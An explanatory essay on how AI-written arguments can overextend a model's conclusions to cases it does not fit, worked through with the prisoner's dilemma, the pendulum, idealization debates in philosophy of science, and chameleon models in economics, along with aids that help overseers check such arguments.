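# Detecting when an AI-written argument goes beyond the model it rests on

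## Background: valid reasoning inside a model and the claim that the model applies

Overextension is the mistake of reasoning correctly about a simplified description and then applying the conclusion to real cases that the description does not fit. Economists, philosophers and policy advisers made this mistake long before AI systems wrote arguments. But people now act on many arguments written by AI, and someone deciding whether to accept one can check it line by line and find nothing wrong. A small example from game theory shows how that can happen.

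### A correct derivation with a false verdict

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The payoffs most often used are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table lists them for one player, and the game is the same for the other.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
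|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Someone might argue as follows.

1. If the other player cooperates, defecting pays 5 and cooperating pays 3.
2. If the other player defects, defecting pays 1 and cooperating pays 0.
3. So defecting pays more whatever the other player does.
4. A rational player takes an option that pays more whatever the other player does.
5. So two rational players both defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.
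6. So rational agents cannot cooperate.

Lines 1 to 5 are the textbook argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that it requires each player to know only their own payoffs. The error is in line 6. Similar claims have appeared in print. Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the commons*, quotes the philosopher Richmond Campbell, who wrote in 1985 that the dilemma suggests "it is impossible for rational creatures to cooperate".

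The first five lines describe players who meet once. Many of the situations that people call prisoner's dilemmas are different. Two rival states set their military budgets every year, and two competing firms set prices again and again; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives both as cases that a repeated game models better. So suppose that the players meet repeatedly, and that each counts a payoff in the next round as worth a fraction d of the same payoff now. (One can also read d as the probability that there will be a next round. The mathematics hardly changes.) Suppose too that each player follows a rule that game theorists call Grim: cooperate until the other player defects, and from then on defect for ever. A player who faces Grim has two income streams to compare:

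- cooperating for ever: 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)
- defecting now: 5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d)

Multiplying both by (1 − d) shows that cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, which means d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At d = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At d = 0.3, defection is worth more, at about 5.4 against 4.3 for cooperation. The threat is credible because once each player expects the other to defect forever, defecting is the best reply. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory experiments, gives the general threshold as g/(1 + g), where g is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. With these payoffs, g is 2/2 = 1, so the threshold is again 0.5.

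Line 6 therefore fails for rational agents who expect to meet again and care enough about it. A 50% chance of another round after each round is enough. Lines 1 to 5 are still correct.

Repetition supports cooperation only when the players don't know which round is the last. If both know, they will defect in that round. They then have nothing to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The threshold of 0.5 is also specific to the pattern in which both players cooperate every time. Players with a lower d could instead take turns, one defecting while the other cooperates. By a similar calculation with these payoffs, permanent retaliation can sustain that arrangement when d is at least 0.25.

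The repeated model shows when players can sustain cooperation, but it doesn't imply that they will cooperate. Permanent defection on both sides remains an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player gains by abandoning alone) however large d is. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects. In the seventh repeated game that subjects played, 14% cooperated in the opening round where the theory rules out sustained mutual cooperation, and 49% did where the theory allows it. The condition therefore matters in practice, but about half the subjects still defected when it was met. One likely reason is doubt about the other player. By the survey's formula, someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to play Grim or always defect needs d to be at least 0.6 for cooperation to be worthwhile. Dal Bó and Fréchette say economists commonly assume that players will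 cooperate wherever an equilibrium permits it. That assumption goes beyond the repeated model, just as line 6 goes beyond the one-shot model, though in a more optimistic direction.

### Derivation, applicability claim, verdict

A model is a simplified description that people use to reason about something else. It can be a set of equations, a game, a thought experiment or a test setting. Its target is the real case, or class of cases, that the conclusion is meant to describe. Nearly every model contains idealizations, which are assumptions that the modeller knows are false of the target but makes anyway to simplify or to isolate one factor. Frictionless planes and fully rational agents are standard examples.

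Philosophers of science separate what one learns about a model from what one learns about its target. Weisberg (2016), in *Modeling*, describes two steps, representing a target by means of a model and analysing the model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, one then still has to "translate" knowledge of the model into knowledge of the target. An argument that rests on a model therefore has three parts:

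- The derivation shows that the model's assumptions entail a result.
- The applicability claim is the premise that those assumptions hold closely enough of the target, or that the result does not depend on the ones that fail.
- The verdict is the final, unconditional conclusion about the target, which a reader is asked to act on.

In the example, lines 1 to 5 are the derivation and line 6 is the verdict. The applicability claim is missing. It would be something like "whenever rational agents could gain by cooperating, their situation is close enough to a single round of this game", which few people would accept.

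A model can apply to a real case without matching it exactly. Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, report a rough consensus among philosophers that an idealized model can explain a real event if its false assumptions don't matter for the purpose at hand. They insist that someone has to show that those assumptions don't matter. Their example is a price war between two gas stations, which resembles a prisoner's dilemma in some respects but not others. To explain the price war with the model, someone has to say why the differences are harmless.

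Whether a difference between a model and reality is harmless depends on the question. Suppose that the payoff for defecting on a cooperator is really 6, not 5. Line 5 still holds, because the argument uses only the order of the payoffs. But the threshold in the repeated game rises from 0.5 to (6 − 3)/(6 − 1) = 0.6, so the original model wrongly implies that two players with d = 0.55 could sustain steady cooperation. A model's domain of validity, the range within which its results are accurate enough to rely on, is therefore a range of questions as well as cases. That range depends partly on the kinds of idealization the model contains.

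Modellers can say in advance which parts of a model to take seriously (Weisberg calls this the "intended scope") and how closely the model must agree with its target (the "fidelity criteria"). His main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households of two groups sit on a grid and move if fewer than 30% of their neighbours are of their own group. Households usually end up with about 70% of their neighbours from their own group. No city is a perfectly regular grid, so a reader has to know whether the grid represents some feature of a city or is only a convenience.

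Overextension means stating a model's result as a conclusion about a target when the applicability claim is false or unsupported. It is also called a level shift, from "true in the model" to "true of the case". The error is in the applicability claim, so the derivation can still be valid.

Research on shared natural resources offers a real case with larger stakes. The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders who share an open pasture will ruin it, since each keeps the whole benefit of adding an animal but bears only part of the damage to the pasture. Later writers turned the story into a prisoner's dilemma. In the version Ostrom presents, two herders each earn 10 if both limit their herds and 0 if neither does, and a herder who alone breaks the limit earns 11 while the other loses 1. William Ophuls concluded in 1973 that environmental problems "cannot be solved through cooperation"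 and that the case for a government with major coercive powers was overwhelming. But herders meet every season. With these payoffs, the formula above gives a threshold of (11 − 10)/(11 − 0), or about 0.09, so two herders who gave next season even a tenth of the weight of this one could keep to the limit.

That calculation does not show what happens on a real pasture with many users who cannot all watch each other. Ostrom, a political economist, questioned a different assumption, that the rules of the game are fixed. She objected that analysts hold the rules constant for convenience, and that readers then take it on faith that they are constant in the field. Unlike prisoners, who cannot change the prosecutor's offer, people who share a resource can sometimes change their rules. At Alanya in Turkey, where unrestrained fishing had led to violence by the early 1970s, a cooperative spent more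 than a decade working out a system in which about 100 fishers draw lots for named fishing spots and then move one spot along each day. As Ostrom describes it, the fishers enforce the system themselves, because whoever has a good spot that day will be there to defend it. Her book also includes cases where users failed, and she argues that advocates of both state control and privatization make claims that are too sweeping.

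Overextension resembles invalid steps and false statements of fact. An invalid step is a mistake in the derivation, such as inferring from lines 1 and 2 that mutual defection is the best outcome for both players. It would be a mistake even if the world matched the model perfectly. A false statement of fact is an explicit, wrong claim about the world, such as "Alanya's fishers have no rules", which a reader can look up. Overextension is not sharply separate from false statements, because a written claim that the model applies is also a premise that can be true or false. Overextension is distinctive mainly because this claim usually stays unwritten and is often a matter of degree.

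Stating a result as conditional on a model is not an error, however unrealistic the model is. For example, "In a single round with these payoffs, each player does better by defecting" is true. Weisberg states a conditional result when he applies Schelling's model to his own racially mixed block in South Philadelphia. He writes that the block is likely to become homogeneous if the model's preferences and movement rules are anything like those of real people. He puts the condition in the same sentence as the prediction. If he had put it ten pages earlier and ended with "integrated blocks do not last", readers would have come away with the unconditional claim.

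An overextended verdict can also be true. Two strangers who trade once and never meet again may fit the one-shot game. If someone tells them that each does better by defecting, but hasn't asked whether they will meet again, the advice is right by luck. Grading only the final answer will not reveal the unchecked assumption.

### Who checks the argument, and with what help

An overseer is the person or trusted AI system that must decide whether to accept an AI system's argument. The overseer can check a long argument by asking whether each line follows from the ones before. With the six lines above, an overseer doing this will rightly pass the first five and might also pass the sixth, where little seems to change except that "players" becomes "agents". More rigorous checking of the same kind does not help much. Even if a computer verified every step in a proof of the 0.5 threshold, the overseer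 would still not know whether two particular fishing crews expect to meet next season. Judging that requires knowledge of the target, and the AI system that wrote the argument may have more of it than the overseer. Researchers have proposed several ways to help overseers in this position, mostly with other errors in mind.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge who knows less than they do. Each debater is meant to gain by exposing what the other has left out. An opponent of line 6 needs only to ask what happens if the players meet again and then produce the calculation. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. A consultant assigned to defend line 6 has no reason to bring up repeated play, so the judge would have to think of it.

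A critic is an AI system asked to find flaws in an argument, or to rate flaws that others claim to have found. A critic that finds flaws also needs to judge how much each one matters. For example, it could correctly object to the six lines that real people are not perfectly rational, that the payoffs are invented, and that the players might meet again. The first two objections do not undermine the argument, because line 6 is only about rational agents and any payoffs in the same order would give the same derivation. An overseer who receives all three objections as an unranked list, or with repeated play ranked last, may be no better off than without the critique.

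A structured argument format is a fixed template that requires an author to state an argument's premises, assumptions, scope and known exceptions separately. For the six lines, the author would have to enter "the players meet once" under assumptions and state under scope which agents the verdict covers. With the two entries close together, an overseer who knows no game theory could see that they conflict. A template can't prevent an author from leaving out the assumption or sincerely writing "all rational agents" under scope.

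## What determines the range over which a model can be trusted

How far someone can trust a model depends on what it leaves out and how much error they can accept. The pendulum is a convenient example because anyone can compare its simplified formula with a more exact one.

### The pendulum

A small weight hangs on a light rod of length L and swings from side to side. Gravity pulls it back towards the lowest point, and the pull is proportional to sin θ, where θ is the rod's angle from the vertical. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ″ the angular acceleration, the equation of motion is

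θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ.

This equation is awkward to solve, so textbooks replace sin θ with θ itself, measured in radians. The two numbers are nearly equal when the angle is small. The period, which is the time for one full swing there and back, then comes out as

T₀ = 2π√(L/g).

The width of the swing does not appear in this formula. A one-metre pendulum should take about 2.01 seconds whether it swings 1 degree to each side or 90. Without the replacement, the period depends on θ₀, the largest angle that the pendulum reaches:

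T = T₀ (1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …).

The remaining terms are also positive. Since sin θ is smaller than θ, the real pull is weaker than the simplified one, so the real swing takes longer.

| Largest angle | The replacement overstates the pull there by | The period exceeds the simple formula by |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 30° | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 90° | 57% | 18% |

The assumption is much further from the truth than the result is, because the weight spends part of every swing at small angles, where the replacement introduces little error. So you can't tell how wrong a conclusion will be just from knowing that an assumption is false, or even how false it is.

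The formula also doesn't suddenly fail at a particular angle. How far it can be used depends on the acceptable error, with a limit of about 23 degrees for an error of 1% and about 7 degrees for 0.1%. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) discusses the same replacement of sin θ by θ in astronomy and adds that a limit that depends on the purpose is still not arbitrary. How finely astronomers can measure an angle is a fact about the world and their instruments.

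The formula is wrong at every angle about whether the width of the swing affects the period at all. It implies no effect, but there is one. Luo and Chua quote the philosopher John Earman's principle that an effect is not genuine if it disappears when the idealizations are removed. The constant period is such an effect, because it disappears when sin θ goes back into the equation.

The pendulum is an easy case because theory gives the size and direction of the error. The philosopher Lawrence Sklar calls such idealizations "controllable", as Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) report in *Deidealization*, though the control is partial because the longer series still assumes no air and a perfectly rigid rod. Nobody has a comparable series for the prisoner's dilemma to show how far two fishing crews depart from the one-shot game as kinship, gossip and next season's catch are added. For models like that,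 a reader has to work out the limits indirectly, and it helps to know why the modeller made the simplification.

### Three reasons to idealize

*Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg 2007) sorts idealizations by the motive for making them. *Idealization* (Elliott-Graves and Weisberg 2014) argues that each kind needs its own justification. Each kind also suggests a different place to look for the point where the model stops working.

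Galilean idealization, which the philosopher Ernan McMullin described in 1985, means simplifying a problem to make calculation possible, intending to correct the simplification later. In Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, the electron obeys Newton's mechanics, although it moves fast enough for relativity to matter slightly. Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity a few years later. The extended theory gave more accurate energy levels and reduces to Bohr's when the electron moves slowly compared with light.

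A correction of this kind shows where the simpler model fails. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas (R is a constant). It treats the molecules as taking up no space and exerting no forces on each other. Van der Waals's equation restores both features with two constants that differ from gas to gas, a for attraction and b for size:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT.

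Van der Waals's equation, with the standard constants for carbon dioxide, gives an estimate of the ideal gas law's error. For a mole of the gas at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the ideal gas law overstates the pressure by about 0.4% in 25 litres, where the gas is at roughly atmospheric pressure, and by about 25% in half a litre. These figures are estimates because van der Waals's equation is itself an idealization with known inaccuracies, but they clearly show that the ideal gas law becomes less accurate as the gas is compressed over this range.

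Until someone corrects a Galilean idealization, its justification depends on the promise of that correction. The philosopher Robert Batterman finds it paradoxical that an assumption should be justified by its own future removal. Knuuttila and Morgan object on more practical grounds that modellers can seldom just reverse a simplification, because the omitted factors may be numerous, hard to specify, or entangled with the ones already in the model. Adding them back can change how the rest works. For example, a second meeting between the two prisoners gives them strategies, such as retaliation, that did not exist in the one-shot game.

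Luo and Chua reply that critics of McMullin have set the standard too high, because nobody ever has a complete description of the target to compare a model with. They argue that a somewhat less idealized model is enough to justify the simpler one within some range, and that finding this range is part of the purpose of comparing them. This weaker standard seems right for the problem of overextension. An overseer needs only a reason to think that the factors omitted from a model of a pasture would not change the conclusion, not a complete description of the pasture. But Knuuttila and Morgan's point still matters in practice, because nobody can assume that the correction will be small where factors interact.

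Minimalist idealization means keeping only the factors that make a difference and leaving the others out for good. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* gives optimality models in evolutionary biology as an example. On one common account, these models describe the role of natural selection correctly and distort only factors such as random drift and migration, which supposedly matter little to the outcome. Such a model stops working where one of those factors starts to matter. In a very small population, chance can outweigh selection, but because the model contains no variable for drift, the calculation will show no sign of the problem. Batterman holds that adding detail to a minimal model defeats its purpose. He may be right about explanation, but it means that information about the model's limits has to come from outside the model.

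Multiple-model idealization means keeping several incompatible models of one thing because no single model suits every purpose. Physicists treat the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid to estimate the energy that holds it together, and as a set of shells to explain why certain numbers of protons or neutrons are especially stable. Because the two models answer different questions about the nucleus, an argument can overextend the liquid-drop model by applying it to a question that needs the shell model. Walmsley criticizes Weisberg's categories of idealization in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, arguing that the minimalist category is too minimal and that the multiple-model category misdescribes ensemble modelling, an important current practice of using many models together.

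### Approximations and stand-in systems

*Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2012) distinguishes approximations from idealizations, a distinction independent of these motives. An approximation is an inexact description of the target itself. An idealization is a second system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the target. This is narrower than using "idealization" for any false assumption, and "stand-in system" would be a plainer name.

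Take a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a thin gas, which slows it in proportion to its speed v. With k for the strength of the friction,

dv/dt = g − kv, so v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

Early in the fall, the first term, gt, is nearly equal to the body's speed. "Its speed is about gt" is an approximation, a slightly wrong statement about the real body. Someone can also imagine another body falling in a vacuum, where v = gt holds exactly, and use it as a stand-in for the real one.

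The arithmetic is the same, but the stand-in, a body falling in a vacuum, has many other properties. It accelerates for ever, whereas the real body levels off at a speed of g/k. When v = gt is used as an approximation, the series shows its limit. It overstates the speed by a fraction of about kt/2, so the error reaches 1% when kt is about 0.02. The stand-in comes with no such error estimate, and a writer who has it in mind can go on deriving results about later and later times. Norton's example is a clay brick, which can stand in for a wooden block if the question is how blocks stack, but not if the question is whether they float.

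A stand-in can be unreliable even when the target gets arbitrarily close to it, as Norton shows with simple geometry. If a sphere of radius 1 is stretched into an ever longer capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends), the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2, which is also the ratio for an infinite cylinder of radius 1. If the same sphere is stretched into an ever longer ellipsoid, its shape also approaches the infinite cylinder, but the ratio approaches 3π/4, about 2.36. The cylinder would therefore give a figure 15% too low for any very long ellipsoid, and stretching the ellipsoid further would not remove the error.

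Similarly, in game theory, the argument for defecting when both players know which round is last applies to a million rounds as well as to ten, but players can sustain cooperation if the game never ends. So for players who reason as the theory assumes, the endless game is a poor model of a very long game with a known end. Resemblance between a model's assumptions and the case is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model can be trusted there. That depends on whether small changes in the assumptions change the result only a little.

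### Friedman, Musgrave and Mäki on false assumptions

Economists have argued about false assumptions for decades, and much of the argument goes back to Friedman's essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). Critics had complained that business people do not and cannot maximize profits in the way economic theory assumes. Friedman replied that the only relevant test of a hypothesis is to compare its predictions with experience. He also wrote that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". His example was that a completely realistic theory of the wheat market would be useless, since it would have to include even the colour of every trader's eyes.

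Friedman is surely right that nobody wants such a theory, but his example conflates incompleteness with falsehood, which Mäki separates in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*. Leaving out eye colour makes a theory incomplete but not false, whereas a theory that assumes firms maximize profits may well be false. Mäki also points out that if unrealistic assumptions were a virtue in themselves, economists could improve their theories by assuming that firms try to maximize their losses.

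Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, traced the trouble to the word "assumption", which covers three different claims. In the prisoner's dilemma, the assumption that the players meet only once can be any of the three.

| Kind of assumption | What the modeller claims | "The players meet once", read this way |
|---|---|---|
| Negligibility | Some factor has a negligible effect on the result | Players may meet again, but it makes no real difference to what they do |
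| Domain | The theory applies only where the assumption holds | The argument covers only players who will not meet again |
| Heuristic | The assumption simplifies the development of the theory | Start with a single round, and bring in repetition afterwards |

The consequences of a false assumption depend on its type. If a negligibility assumption is false, the omitted factor matters and the prediction can be wrong. If a domain assumption is false of some case, the theory doesn't apply to that case, and if it is false of every case, the theory can't be tested. Musgrave therefore reversed Friedman's slogan, writing that more unrealistic domain assumptions make a theory less testable "and hence less significant" (quoted in Caamaño Alegre, 2020, *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*). False heuristic assumptions are expected early in a theory's development, but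 a result that still depends on one is provisional.

Musgrave conjectured that an assumption may begin as a claim of negligibility, become a domain assumption when critics attack it, and end up as a mere heuristic device. He thought people would not notice the change if they did not distinguish these kinds of assumption. With the prisoners, for example, an author might conclude that rational agents cannot cooperate, treating repetition as negligible. When a critic works out the threshold of 0.5, the author might reply that the argument was only ever about single encounters. When the critic points out that neighbours, firms and states meet repeatedly, the author might answer that every theory has to start somewhere.

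None of these replies is unreasonable on its own, but each one reduces what the model can support, while the claim "rational agents cannot cooperate" stays the same. By the last reply, the model no longer supports a conclusion about real agents and is only the beginning of a theory. Musgrave's conjecture thus describes one way an argument can become overextended after it is made, without any new mistake in the derivation. It does not establish how often this happens. An argument format that recorded the status of each assumption would at least make the change traceable.

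Mäki has refined this scheme and tried to defend Friedman. In *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth*, Mäki (2000) distinguishes a factor whose effect nobody can detect from one whose effect is negligible. At 10 degrees, the pendulum's extra 0.2% is easy to detect with a good clock but negligible for a school experiment. He also divides the domain category and adds joint negligibility assumptions, which are about several factors together. These matter for long arguments, because ten omissions that each shift a result by 0.2% are harmless individually, but together they shift it by 2% if they all act in the same direction. On the main dispute, Mäki sides with Musgrave except over early-step assumptions (his term for the heuristic kind), where he does not accept that Musgrave has refuted Friedman.

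In his more sympathetic reading, Mäki argues that Friedman's essay is a mixture of claims that do not all fit together, one of which is quite moderate. Friedman wrote that the relevant question about assumptions is whether they are "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand". On this reading, truth matters to the degree that the purpose requires. A successful prediction is then indirect evidence that the assumptions are close enough, and leaving out eye colour amounts to claiming that it is negligible. Mäki acknowledges that he is partly rewriting the essay to fit his own view. Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman’s “On the methodology of positive economics” (“F53”)*, gives another reason for caution about the slogan. Friedman uses the word "assumption" 73 times in the essay and puts it in scare quotes about half the time, including in the sentence containing the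 slogan, and he often leaves unclear what the quotation marks mean.

If Mäki is right, Friedman and Musgrave agree that a false assumption can be acceptable when the error is small enough for the job, but they differ over how to find out whether it is. Friedman thought only the predictions could show this, so that testing the assumptions and testing the theory "reduce to one test". The pendulum shows the problem with relying on predictions alone. If someone times thousands of swings of 5 degrees, the simple formula will be right to within about 0.05% every time, but those results do not show how wrong it is at 90 degrees. To find the limit, the experimenter has to try wider swings or examine the assumption that sin θ equals θ. Often only the second is possible. A government, for example, cannot run a trial arms race to see whether the one-shot game predicts it well.

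Friedman recognized that a model's good record on one problem does not carry over to every other problem. He saw no inconsistency in treating the same firm as a perfect competitor for one problem and as a monopolist for another. He also thought cigarette makers would respond to a tax increase differently in wartime. The purpose and the circumstances therefore both matter, although his essay gives no general account of how.

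### Adequacy for a purpose

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that we should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than whether it is true or has been confirmed by observations, because modellers usually know from the outset that some of its assumptions are false. Talk of confirming a model is risky because it can seem to justify trusting the model in general, and people then trust results that the model was never fit to deliver.

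Parker defines two kinds of adequacy. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, and correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate in that instance, even if the same method would often give wrong answers about other changes in the climate. An overseer usually needs the second kind of adequacy, which is more demanding. The advice to the two strangers in the previous section had only the first kind, because it was right by luck.

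Whether a model is adequate for a type of use depends on how well it matches its target, who uses it, by what method, in what circumstances and for what goal. Parker's example is a computer model of storm surges, the local rises in sea level near a hurricane. Its developers want forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center to use it to predict correctly whether the water at given places will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours. If the model is adequate for that, it is adequate when used by trained forecasters who follow a set procedure, with the power on and in a climate like today's.

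The same things matter for the pendulum. If a clockmaker uses the simple formula to choose the length of a pendulum that will swing 10 degrees to each side, the clock will lose nearly three minutes a day. That is too much for a clock, but the clockmaker can correct it by comparing the clock with a better one and shortening the rod slightly. The formula is therefore adequate when the method includes this adjustment. If the oil later thickens and the swing shrinks to 8 degrees, this change in circumstances will make the clock gain about a minute a day, even though the formula, the clock and the purpose are the same.

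Parker gives examples in which the model's fit with its target is not the main problem. Very accurate equations can be so complicated that the user cannot see the explanation in them. A simplification in a forecasting model can amplify the errors forecasters commonly make in estimating the starting conditions, although the model would do well with better estimates. Errors can also cancel out, so a model with two large errors in opposite directions may predict better than one with a single moderate error. This means one often can't judge a model's parts separately.

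An evaluator can judge whether a model is adequate for its intended use by looking at how it is built. A climate model with no ocean currents, for example, is unsuitable for studying how currents will change. The evaluator can also test the model in its intended use, but for many important questions that is undesirable or impossible. Engineers do not want to wait for a nuclear reactor accident to learn whether their model can predict the spread of radioactive material. They can test it on other substances in other places, but success on flat land is only weak evidence that the model will work for a reactor among hills.

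One objection to Parker's view is that it sets such a high standard that evaluators will rarely reach a conclusion. The philosopher Joel Katzav makes this complaint about climate models, and suggests that scientists should ask only whether a model's results are real possibilities, which means roughly that nothing known rules them out. Parker replies that showing possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one for a model to serve than accurate prediction. Her reply is also useful for writing or checking an argument, because a model that is not good enough to support a conclusion about what will happen may still support one about what could happen.

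A second objection is that the view is too narrow, because scientists sometimes want an accurate description for its own sake. Parker sees no reason why accurate description cannot be one of the purposes. Another objection is that the view leads people to blame good models for their users' failings. She replies that such a model is inadequate only for that use, and that the remedy may be to change the model, the method or the user's training.

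The remaining objection is that attention to users and circumstances obscures the importance of representing the target accurately. Parker agrees that accurate models are often desirable, but she holds that impractical features can stop scientists just as surely as inaccurate ones. This seems right for a model in regular use, but it is less reassuring when someone wants to apply the model to something new. Jacquart (2016), in *Similarity, Adequacy, and Purpose*, argues that extending a model depends on how similar it is to its target, and that being adequate for one purpose is not enough. For example, a model that is adequate because two errors cancel will fail if one error grows in a new setting while the other stays the same. Parker need not deny this, since her view already requires fresh evidence for each new use. But the features that make a model adequate today can differ from those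 that make it safe to extend.

### When the maker and the user are different people

All of this is easiest when one person builds the model, knows its weak points and decides what to use it for. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, hold that data are representations people produce in the course of an inquiry, and that we should judge them, like theoretical models, by their fitness for particular purposes. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, replies that adequacy-for-purpose may not be a good way to evaluate data when different people generate and use them. She develops the point with a case from microbiome research, the study of communities of microbes, and proposes separating three meanings of "data model".

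The difficulty could easily arise in a field like that. One laboratory might sequence the DNA in a set of samples, discard what looks like noise and publish a table of the microbes it found. Years later, another might use the table to study rare species, which are the ones most likely to have been discarded as noise. The first laboratory could not have judged whether the table was adequate for a study it didn't foresee, and the second may not know what the first discarded.

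Wallis's challenge casts doubt on whether anyone can carry out the evaluation, because neither party has all the information it requires. It doesn't refute Parker's definition, since the table either is or isn't adequate for studying rare species, regardless of who can tell. The challenge concerns data, but the same problem can arise with a theoretical model. An overseer who reads an AI system's argument is in much the same position as the second laboratory. The overseer knows what decision depends on the verdict but may not know which simplifications went into the model behind the argument.

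## How a result is carried past the model's limits, and when that is justified

A reader who knows a model only through an argument has to judge the argument's wording as well as its mathematics. Even when every line of a derivation is correct, one missing or altered word can make the conclusion broader than the derivation supports.

### Slips between the analysis and the conclusion

An author may state a condition in the analysis and drop it from the conclusion. Aristotle described this fallacy in *Sophistical Refutations*. Its Latin name, *secundum quid*, means "in a certain respect", because the author treats a claim that is true only in a certain respect as true without qualification. For example, water boils at 100°C at sea level but at about 70°C near the top of Everest. A climber who forgets that the first figure applies at sea level will underestimate how long potatoes take to cook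 near the summit.

An argument may carry a result past its model when a word shifts from its technical sense to its everyday one. Economists call a distribution of goods efficient if nobody could gain without someone else losing. A country where one person owns everything can meet that definition, since giving anything to the others would leave the owner with less. So a proof that a market is efficient in this sense does not show that it serves people well, even though "efficient" sounds like praise in everyday use.

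An argument may take a model that shows something can happen and conclude that it generally does. Schelling's model shows that mild preferences about neighbours can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods, but not that segregation usually arises this way. In many American cities, restrictive covenants and mortgage lenders also kept Black families out of white areas.

A writer may apply a result about a part to the whole. A household that spends less will usually save more, but if all households cut their spending in a recession, they also cut each other's incomes, and their total savings may not rise. A writer can make the same mistake when moving between levels of description. The laws that govern a collision between two molecules work equally well in reverse, and a writer might wrongly conclude that milk can be expected to unmix itself from coffee, which nobody has seen happen.

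An assumption may also change status when someone challenges it, as Musgrave conjectured. Suppose an adviser recommends cutting a state pension based on a model in which everyone plans their savings perfectly. When a colleague points out that some people don't plan, the adviser replies that the model is only a benchmark, but doesn't change the recommendation.

An overseer who knows little about the subject can still catch a dropped condition, or a "can" that has become "generally", by comparing the conclusion with the analysis. A word whose meaning has shifted is harder to catch, because it looks the same in both places and the overseer has to know its technical definition. To see why savings don't add up across households, the overseer needs to know that one household's spending is another's income. A change in a claim's status may be visible only when someone compares the original claim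 with the author's later replies.

### Chameleon models

A change of status can also happen across a whole profession, without any one person intending it. The finance economist Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, calls a model a chameleon if its assumptions have dubious connections to the real world but people still apply its conclusions to the economy without enough criticism. In a passage that Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes from an earlier version of the essay, the process goes roughly like this:

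1. An economist, Q, builds a model, perhaps only to explore what follows from certain assumptions. Its terms sound like the real economy, and its assumptions are not so odd that anyone would dismiss them at once.
2. Other people write "Q shows that X". This is shorthand for "Q shows that X follows from certain assumptions".
3. Some readers forget that it is shorthand and treat X as a plausible claim about the economy.
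4. A sceptic questions the assumptions. Defenders reply that all models have unrealistic assumptions, or that people must take X seriously until data refute it.
5. X stays in the debate, although nobody has compared the assumptions with the world.

Pfleiderer accepts step 1, because he thinks a model can belong on the bookshelf just by being logically correct. He objects when a model's defenders call it a bookshelf model while it is being challenged, then go back to using it as a guide to the real economy once the challenge is over.

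Pfleiderer's remedy is what he calls the real-world filter. The Japanese economics blogger himaginary (2014) quotes his account of it at length in *カメレオン*. Before people apply a model, they should compare its assumptions with what they already know, asking whether it omits important factors and whether the people in it do things that real people probably cannot do. Pfleiderer answers the objection that such a filter is subjective by saying that everyone already uses one. Nobody would wait for a test before dismissing a theory that the height of last year's leading male actors determines this year's inflation. Reasonable people start from different beliefs, but he doesn't think this obliges them to take seriously a model that ignores factors they know to be of first importance.

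One of his examples is the claim that high leverage is optimal for banks. A highly leveraged bank funds itself mostly with borrowed money, including deposits, and uses little of its shareholders' money. *Why High Leverage is Optimal for Banks* (DeAngelo and Stulz, 2013) presents a model with this conclusion. In the model, customers accept a lower return on deposits because they can get at the money easily, so deposits are a cheap source of funds. The abstract, unlike the title, says that the result holds "under idealized conditions", with no taxes, no deposit insurance and no agency problems, which arise when the people who run or own a bank profit at others' expense.

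Suppose a bank has assets of 100, 5 provided by shareholders and 95 by lenders. It can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 15, which loses 2.5 on average. The shareholders can lose at most their 5, so on average they gain 2.5. The lenders, or the taxpayers who insure them, lose 10 half the time. If the shareholders had provided 20, they would bear the whole loss of 15 and would refuse the gamble. Regulators limit leverage partly to prevent such gambles. A model without agency problems or deposit insurance excludes them by assumption, so anyone who cites it against a limit on leverage has assumed the answer to much of the dispute.

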